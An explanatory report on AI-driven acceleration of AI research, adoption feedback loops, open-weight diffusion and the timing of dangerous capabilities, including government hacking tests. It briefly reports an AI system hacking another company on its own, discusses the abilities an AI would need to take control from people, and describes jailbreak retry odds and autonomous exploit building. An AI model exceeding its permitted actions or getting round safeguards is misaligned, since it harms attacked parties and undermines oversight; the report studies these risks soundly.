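The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude reached 26 per cent in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold uplift, AI would also have to speed up most of the work that people still lead. The trend may matter more than the level. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends it to predict that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

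#### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it when overall progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was "well short of" such a doubling. In its public risk report in August, it still put the speed-up from AI below twofold.

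METR also read a less definite, private version of the August report. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

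In a filing to investors in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes it already has. With an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3, nobody can say exactly when a company passed 2, so a rule that depends on that moment leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

### Surveys and trials

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers were allowed to use AI on some tasks and not on others. They took about 20 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown no longer applies. But the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

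METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. Six months later, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged its data unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have understated AI's benefits. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who joined. It also could not reliably time people who had several AI agents working at once.

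Researchers have therefore had to rely more on surveys just as the effect has become large. In a May 2026 METR survey, the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) had expected the figure for speed to be higher. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. The two groups did different work, but the comparison suggests the survey answers are too high.

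Anthropic's surveys have similar problems. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR replied that the survey was small, with coarse answer options and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that the report had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it.

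By March the median employee in another Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were literally true, Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. In October the staff polls gave a figure three times as high. Employees may well have noticed a real change, since the models had improved a lot, but nobody has checked their answers against a controlled measure.

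### Other explanations for the acceleration

Progress can speed up without help from AI. It may have sped up recently because companies have been expanding a new method of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. This training used only a little of their computing power at first, so they could multiply the amount many times without buying many more chips. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early in the year, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. In a comment on another forum, Popst adds that progress had already accelerated in 2024, at least 18 months before AI helped researchers much with their code.

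Popst's timing is a good reason not to credit AI with the acceleration of 2024. It explains METR's finding less well, because METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and already includes most of that faster period. To explain the finding, training methods would need to have sped up progress a second time. They may have, since METR thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025.

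Another possibility is that a larger family of models caused a single jump in scores. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that scores jumped when the Mythos family appeared and then kept rising at the old rate. This is hard to maintain because the scores of unreleased models continued to rise faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph by model family and found that a jump followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If so, AI may still be speeding up research, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

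Hiring and more computing power at Anthropic may also have contributed. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic attributed an earlier rise in its trend to specific discoveries that people made without much help from AI, according to a passage that andsoitis reposted on a discussion site. More computing power for experiments would also speed up research. Kwa estimates that a company that triples its computing power each year increases its effective research input about 1.6-fold from that alone. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but chips can also be used to run experiments.

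Finally, the scores may have risen faster than the abilities they are supposed to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already answer most of the questions correctly. Nearly all the public evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and companies can train models on similar tasks without making them much better at open-ended research.

#### Data that would separate the explanations

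CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the indicators worth watching into measures of broad ability, tests of AI research skills and signs from inside AI companies. Broad measures can establish that progress has sped up, but inside information is needed to find out why. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen | Data that would test it |
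|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up researchers | The pace keeps rising as AI improves, mostly in the work where staff use it most | Progress and AI use at each stage of training, and how staff divide their time |
| A new training method | Gains shrink once the method uses a large share of computing power | Spending on each kind of training over time |
| One larger family of models | Scores jump once, then rise at the old rate | Scores and training compute for every new model, including unreleased ones |
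| More chips or staff | Progress follows chips and hiring more closely than AI use | Computing power for experiments, and numbers of researchers |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise faster on familiar tests than on new ones | Results on tasks that people wrote after training ended |

Anthropic already has some of these data. METR saw figures for training compute and staff numbers, but Bot Mutiny points out that the public report does not break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage of training. In a July note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR researchers (2026) welcome what companies have published so far and point to a list of further facts they would like.

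Public contests can provide a little evidence of how much AI is speeding up research. METR has classified the contributions of people and AI agents to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Anyone can inspect every improvement, but a method that works on a small model may not work on one the size of Claude.

Revenue growth can mislead as an independent check on AI acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) shows the leading companies' combined revenue growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, which would have happened even if neither company's growth had accelerated.

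### Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence

If AI did cause most of the acceleration, each speed-up might lead to another. If that happens, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

A hypothetical example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace, and progress is now twice as fast.

| What happens to the pace | Time to superintelligence |
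|---|---|
| It returns to the old rate after one more year | 9 years |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
| It doubles after every two years' worth of progress | 23 months |
| It doubles after every one year's worth of progress | Just under 12 months |

All four cases start from the same measurement. METR's figure of 1.9 is also a single rate for the whole year after October 2025, so it cannot be used to tell whether the pace was still rising at the end. AI's share of the acceleration probably rose, since METR thinks other causes were important at first. This is some evidence of compounding, but it depends on METR's judgement about causes, the least certain part of the assessment.

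Even the second row requires AI to keep improving as a research assistant. Cotra explains that ideas get harder to find, while the number of human researchers is growing at about its old rate. If AI's speedup of their work stayed at ten times, progress would gradually slow. The speedup has to keep growing to hold the pace at double, and grow faster still for the pace to increase.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. METR's July note lists several ways an acceleration could lose momentum, including shortages of data or chips for experiments, and AI that gets better at research without getting better at much else. METR researchers did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.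 They considered the least certain part of the loop to be how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is also the number Cotra's extrapolation depends on most.

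## How wider adoption feeds back into capability

AI companies need money for chips to train models and run experiments, and most of it comes from customers or from investors who expect customers. Wider adoption therefore gives AI capabilities a second way to compound, alongside the research loop inside the companies. When people use AI at work, they help pay for the next system and show its developers what to fix. AI may also help build the chips, data centres and factories that later systems need. These loops are slower than the research loop, but they add hardware and information about the outside world, which better software alone cannot provide.

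### Revenue, chips and training runs

According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Both companies use some of their chips to train better models and others to run models for paying customers. A better model attracts more customers, whose payments fund more chips.

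If a company can rent chips that already exist, one round of this loop might take less than a year, with a few months for training and testing and a few more for customers to sign up. If somebody first has to make the chips and build a data centre, a round takes more like two or three years. Investors can shorten the wait by paying before the revenue arrives.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than the chip industry because other organisations still use much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI points out that this faster growth may end within a few years. If the leading companies use a fifth of all new computing power, and their purchases grow fourfold a year while total production grows 2.5-fold, their share would rise 1.6-fold a year and reach the entire supply in about three and a half years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Spending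 on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so Epoch thinks speeding up production enough to keep the old pace would require dramatic economic changes.

Researchers at Epoch have described both a shortage of chips and a possible glut. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Rental prices also suggested a shortage. Todd reported in the spring that the cost of renting chips, which normally falls by about 30 per cent a year, had risen by 30 per cent in four months.

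*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the leading developers' revenue will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But using only a fifth of the planned computing power to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion, so the industry is building for faster growth than it has had so far. Current prices are unlikely to last, however. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

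### More agents without more ability

More chips let a company run more copies of a model as well as train a better one. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the difference came from newer chips, which run agents faster than their calculating speed alone would suggest.

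Two such years would multiply the possible number of agents by 4.6 × 4.6, or about 21. A company that could run 100,000 agents at the start could run about 2.1 million by the end, even if none of them had become better at its work.

Running more agents can partly make up for each agent's limited ability when a computer can check the results. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, 21 agents have a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. In practice the gain would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the extra agents may add little, and someone has to spend more time choosing between their answers.

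Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow, and its May analysis describes one reason. Running a model requires both calculation and moving data in and out of memory. Chips had been improving faster at moving data, with total memory bandwidth growing 4.1-fold a year and calculating power 3.4-fold. Agents that work with long documents spend much of their time waiting for memory, so their capacity can grow with memory bandwidth for a while, but in the long run it is limited by the slower growth in calculating power. Gains from switching to newer chips also run out once most of the chips in use are new, until the next generation arrives.

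Even with slower growth, the number of AI agents could be enormous. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that most limits chip production, to estimate how many agents the resulting chips could run. Running day and night, agents based on today's best models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. These figures measure only hours, not the quality of the work, and delays in building data centres could leave some of the chips idle.

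### Learning from use

When an AI agent fails at bookkeeping in a real firm, it leaves a record of a task someone wanted done and how the attempt went wrong. The developer can change the agent's instructions or tools within days. To change the model itself, they may have to build practice tasks around the failure and wait for the next round of training, which takes months.

This loop matters most if AI runs short of data. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of economic models, considers the possibility that research needs information that only real economic activity generates. If so, a lack of this information would eventually hold back even a large number of "virtual Einsteins" unless the economy grew too. This would support Reed's argument that AI has to work in the wider economy before it can become superintelligent in most fields.

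If AI systems need experience from real use to improve, slow adoption would also slow their gains in capability. Hospitals that refused to use AI would deprive it of the experience it needed to get better at running hospitals, but they would not slow its progress in programming or mathematics, which it can practise without them. Even where AI is adopted, developers may not be able to use all the information from their customers, since business contracts often forbid training on customers' data.

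### Chips, data centres and robots

*Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) describes how the leading maker of AI chips now uses AI in its own engineering. Better chips run better AI, which can then help design the next chips. Each cycle takes years because companies still have to test the design, mass-produce the chips and install them in data centres. AI might find a better layout in a day without shortening those later stages much.

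Past research on chips has been unusually productive. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce researching it. If discoveries in other industries did not contribute, this implies returns of roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1, so the chip loop looks strong as well as slow. AI could also help plan data centres and their power supplies, but builders would still have to wait for equipment, permits and grid connections.

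The longest loop would begin when robots could build and run factories that made more robots, chips and power stations. Suppose that each year a fully automated factory system built new machinery equal to half its existing stock, while a tenth of the old machinery wore out. The stock would grow by 40 per cent a year and double about every two years. If the machines also got better at building machines, each doubling would take less time than the last.

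Today people are involved at nearly every stage of such a system. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so this loop has barely started, and an explosion in software capabilities could be over before the loop mattered. Automating industry would also weaken one protection against dangerous AI. An AI that depended on people for chips, electricity and repairs would have a reason to keep them alive, and people could withhold those things.

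### How fast adoption is moving

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The evidence from revenue is less consistent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had hardly changed in two months. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) attributes these figures to The Wall Street Journal and quotes OpenAI's reply that it is "rapidly growing". At fivefold annual growth, revenue would have risen by about 30 per cent in that time. But two months of data from one company are weak evidence of total demand,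 because customers may have moved to its rivals.

AI's ability to do paid work has grown much faster. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It puts the company's previous model, Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent each.

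The index measures what AI could do for clients, not how much work they give it. When agents succeed on 41 per cent of projects, a client still has to check every project and find someone to redo more than half of them. Adoption could therefore lag far behind the index, then speed up once agents are reliable enough that clients can check less.

Adoption can also be very quick where nobody has to approve it. A mathematician can start using a new model the day it comes out. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, though some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

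#### What the employment figures can and cannot tell

American unemployment was only 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). These figures show no mass replacement of workers, but white-collar jobs look weaker. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (reported in Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

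The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause. But the size of the gap depends on the trend chosen for comparison, and employers may also have hired less because of borrowing costs or because they had overhired during the pandemic. Layoffs are easier to count but also hard to interpret. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. A company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or use AI to avoid hiring without announcing anything.

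Building AI also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs relative to the earlier trend, more than all the layoffs that companies attributed to AI. Economic growth is similarly ambiguous. According to Epoch's May analysis, the St. Louis Fed estimated that AI-related investment accounted for almost 40 per cent of American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of that growth came from building capacity, whether or not anyone would later use it productively.

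### What growth models assume about the remaining human work

Economic models differ in their predictions of explosive growth mainly because they are built on different assumptions about the work AI cannot do. In today's economy, machines and workers mostly complement each other. A firm that doubles its excavators without hiring more drivers gets little extra digging done. Long-run growth in rich countries, about 2 per cent a year per person, has therefore depended on technology that makes each worker more productive.

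Trammell and Korinek find that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even if technology stopped improving. If technology kept improving, growth would keep accelerating. The need for natural resources would slow this down. If land and other resources received 5 per cent of all income and machines did everything else, output in a standard model would eventually grow 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times today. With technology improving by 1 per cent a year, growth would rise from 1.5 per cent to 20 per cent and stay there.

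The result is different if some tasks still need people. Imagine an economy with 100 tasks, all essential and needed in equal amounts. Machines are plentiful, and as AI takes over tasks, workers move to the ones that remain. When people do only 50 of the tasks, each of those has twice as many workers as before, so output doubles. The table compares two ways automation could proceed.

| Year | Output if AI takes over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year | Output if AI takes over ten of the original tasks each year |
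|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.9 | Limited only by machines |

In the first case, output grows by 11 per cent every year as long as some human tasks remain. In the second, growth is similar for the first three years, but output doubles in the ninth. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent growth would fit the first case if AI took over 4 to 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. A few years of growth figures are not enough to tell which path an economy is on.

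Forecasts based on a list of today's tasks may also make full automation look closer than it is. Technology has always created new work, such as web development, and Trammell and Korinek warn that these forecasts can miss it. But they argue that technology cannot keep creating new work for people forever, because people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

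#### Automating research but not production

AI might take over research while people still do much of the production work. If ideas get harder to find as quickly as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole economy, this would not cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that it would make long-run growth only 50% faster. However, there could first be a burst of very fast progress while companies move large amounts of computing power into research. If that progress led to machines that could also do the production work, the faster growth might become permanent.

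Competition could also hold research back. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit before somebody makes a better one. If AI led to new inventions every week, each might become obsolete before it had paid for itself, and companies would invest less. This argument may not apply well to AI companies, which are willing to lose money for years to stay ahead.

Most of the models in the review predict that growth would accelerate if AI automated both production and research, even if ideas kept getting harder to find. More output would pay for more machines, some of which would do research, and their discoveries would raise output again. Growth would eventually slow when resources became the main constraint, but it could accelerate for a long time first.

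Trammell and Korinek found no sign of this in data up to 2025. Economic growth was not rising, and computers' share of investment was not growing rapidly. They added that these data cannot rule out a sudden transformation that starts with research.

### Early exposure or a hidden build-up

Wide adoption could make progress safer. When thousands of organisations use a system, they find many of its faults in ordinary work, where a mistake may lose a client money rather than cause a disaster. Many people also get access to similar abilities, so no single company or government holds all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that society can adapt to AI as a normal technology depends on this kind of experience. But sales also help fund the next system, which leaves less time to apply the lessons from the current one.

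When adoption is slow, AI capabilities can build up before most people feel their effects. A hospital that adopts a better system every year has to make three moderate changes in three years, but one that waits until the third year because of regulation or doubts about reliability has to make them all at once. Many hospitals may do this at the same time if they were waiting for the same improvement in reliability or change in the law.

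Slow adoption also might not slow development much. If the chip glut that Li and Bye consider possible occurred, AI companies could use the chips that customers did not want for their own research. Weak sales would eventually make it harder to pay for more chips, but for a year or two they could strengthen the research loop.

Most of the current build-up consists of abilities that people can buy but have not learned to use. Wissner-Gross (2026), in *Welcome to December 6, 2026*, a roundup of AI news, repeats an estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months ahead of its public ones. That lead is small at the usual pace of progress, but if research sped up a great deal, the same 1.7 months would leave customers testing systems far weaker than the company's own.

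Whether it is safer to sell a model widely or to limit its sales depends on the danger. Wide use is a good way to find out whether a model gives bad legal advice, but it gives much less evidence about how a model would behave if it could take control from people. Limiting sales would not remove the danger of a takeover as long as the company kept using its best models to build better ones.

### How open-weight models spread an ability

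Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify the model. Once people have downloaded it, the developer cannot take it back or reliably prevent misuse. People the developer would have refused as customers can then use abilities it spent heavily to develop.

Open-weight models have been catching up with earlier closed models within months. Epoch found in October that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier. Wissner-Gross puts the gap in general ability at three to six months.

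Epoch also tested GLM-5.3 on a common weakness in software. When developers publish a security fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, then attack people who have not yet received the update. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model developed such attacks against six recent versions of the Firefox browser, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The tests ran in an isolated environment, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

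Attackers may also take time to adopt a new ability. Between June and September 2026, Epoch's polls detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although AI-assisted attacks rose later in the autumn. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and prepare fixes, but a fix protects people only after they install it.

When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, software companies and governments have perhaps six months to prepare before a freely available model can do the same. If AI research sped up everywhere, that time could shrink. If only the leading companies sped up, open-weight models might fall further behind, which would slow the spread of dangerous skills but leave more power with a few companies. Cheap open-weight models also take some customers away from those companies, leaving them less money for the next training run.

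## When dangerous capabilities would become visible

The months before a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models help defenders only if somebody knows the ability exists. A system can have an ability before its developer has tested for it, and the developer can know for some time before anyone else does. So there are four moments to distinguish: when a system first has a dangerous ability, when its developer finds out, when outsiders find out, and when the ability does harm.

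OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can break into well-protected computer networks, had passed through the first three by the end of 2026. It gained this ability during training, and OpenAI found it in its own tests before release. The company delayed public access, then announced the model on 3 September with a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. No earlier model had reached that rating, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. British government testers published their own results three months later.

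ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system trained to look for security weaknesses acted on its own to hack another company. In such cases, the developer may first learn what its system can do from the harm it causes.

The length of each gap depends partly on the size of the steps between systems.

| Gap | What sets its length | If steps are small | If one step is very large |
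|---|---|---|---|
| From having the ability to the developer knowing | How often and how well the developer tests | Earlier systems partly succeed, so testers know where to look | The first sign may be complete success |
| From the developer knowing to outsiders knowing | Release dates, disclosure and outside testing | Outsiders can extrapolate from systems already on sale | No public system resembles the new one |
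| From outsiders knowing to harm | Safeguards, defences, and how soon attackers get the ability and learn to use it | Weaker systems probably do smaller harm first | The first harm may be severe |

Gradual but very fast progress would fall between the last two columns, because each intermediate system might be the newest for only a few weeks.

### Steady skill and sudden danger

In the earlier example of a 20-step break-in, danger rose suddenly because any failure ended the attempt. The second column of the table gives the chance of success under that rule. The other two columns give the chance if the system can try each step a second time, and if it can start the whole attack again up to nine times.

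| Success rate at each step | One attempt, no retries | One attempt, one retry per step | At least one success in ten attempts without retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 15% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 1% | 44% | 11% |
| 90% | 12% | 82% | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

If the system can retry failed steps, its overall success rate still rises steeply, but the rise comes earlier. A system that succeeds at 80 per cent of steps will almost always fail at this attack if one mistake ends it, but will succeed almost half the time if it can try each step twice. The number of retries depends on the defence. A failed step on an unmonitored network only wastes time, but on a well-monitored one it may alert a security team that shuts the attacker out. A model that does very well in a test without defenders could therefore do badly against a company that has them.

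The figures also assume that each step succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one missing skill may cause several failures. In the extreme case, the system either has the skills a particular network requires and completes every step, or lacks them and fails at the start. An 80 per cent success rate per step would then mean an 80 per cent success rate for whole attacks, and the two rates would rise together. Retrying would not help, because the second attempt would fail for the same reason as the first.

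Real steps also differ in difficulty. If 17 of the 20 are trivial and the system manages each of the other three 80 per cent of the time, it completes 51 per cent of attacks. If it cannot do one step at all, it completes no attacks, even if it almost never fails at the others. A single improvement could then take it from never succeeding to nearly always succeeding. Someone who counted only completed attacks would get no warning of this, but if they recorded where each attempt stopped, they would see that all of them stopped at the same step.

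The same reasoning applies to whole abilities. To take control from people, an AI might need to be good at hacking, persuasion and carrying out long plans in secret. If these abilities arrive years apart, researchers can study the early ones while AI systems still lack the others. But the early ones keep improving. If persuasion arrived three years after hacking, the first system able to do both would be much better at hacking than taking control required, and the danger would rise abruptly when the last ability arrived.

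### Britain's test networks

Outsiders can measure hacking better than any other dangerous ability, because a break-in either works or fails, and testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The number of steps completed was a better warning than the number of completed attacks, because Opus 4.6 was getting halfway on average without ever finishing.

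These results do not fit the simplest version of the 20-step example. If all 32 steps were equally hard and allowed no retries, a model that finished 30 per cent of the time would succeed at about 96 per cent of steps, and its failed attempts would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's failed attempts completed about 18. It probably reached a few hard steps late in the attack, or hit its computing limit.

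Later that spring, results improved without a new model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, which the earlier version had never completed, in three of ten.

AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a much harder network. It follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, and its builders left no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12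 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public can do with the model. The result of 12 successes out of 12 is also compatible with a true success rate of about 80 per cent.

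Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The security firm Irregular compared the same two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on a wider range of problems. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a large improvement, though a less dramatic one than the apparent jump from no successes to only successes.

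| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Irregular's real-system challenges: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Success rates roughly doubled on most of Irregular's tests and more than quadrupled on the easy challenges. That is a big gain for one generation, and in a long attack it could be enough to take a model from always failing to always succeeding. So the network result is better evidence of a threshold than of a leap in underlying skill, although the difference matters little to a company with a similar network. The zeros on the elite challenges are not very reassuring, since GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on Zero Energy.

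Models now always beat Zero Energy, so the success rate can no longer show improvement, but time and cost still can. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks lagged behind AI's hacking ability. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries including Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software companies were soon fixing flaws at record rates, but on 22 September *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials were still saying something similar on 3 November, although the Linux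 operating system's developers alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that attackers had reportedly used one of the AI hacking tools involved to break into the European Commission's systems in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same tool.

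The rise in attacks had been under way for perhaps two months before the authorities described it. Victims have to notice an attack, investigate it and report it, and somebody has to collect enough reports to see a pattern. A government that waits for attack statistics before it acts will be late by at least as long as this process takes.

The attacks are also weak evidence of what the best models could do. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that this may change if somebody designs tools for stealth.

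Attacks began to rise roughly when one would expect from the spread of open models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in AISI's tests. AISI put the gap at six to ten months in 2025. Four months after Mythos Preview's success in April is August, just before the rise. This is suggestive at most, because AISI made its comparison before any open model had matched the spring's gains, and it cautioned that the gap might change.

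Safeguards on closed models can also delay harm from a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded. OpenAI therefore also monitors accounts and applies stricter rules to those it considers risky, which limits how often one person can try.

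### Why biology is harder to judge

In biology, nobody can run the equivalent of Zero Energy, because testers cannot let people attempt the dangerous task. They have to measure harmless skills that resemble parts of it. Laboratory work is also slow, and much of it depends on manual skill that a chatbot can describe but cannot provide.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This result does not rule out a small benefit, and experts might gain more or less than novices. Companies had already released better models by the time the trial appeared in February 2026, and by December the models used in it were well over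 a year old.

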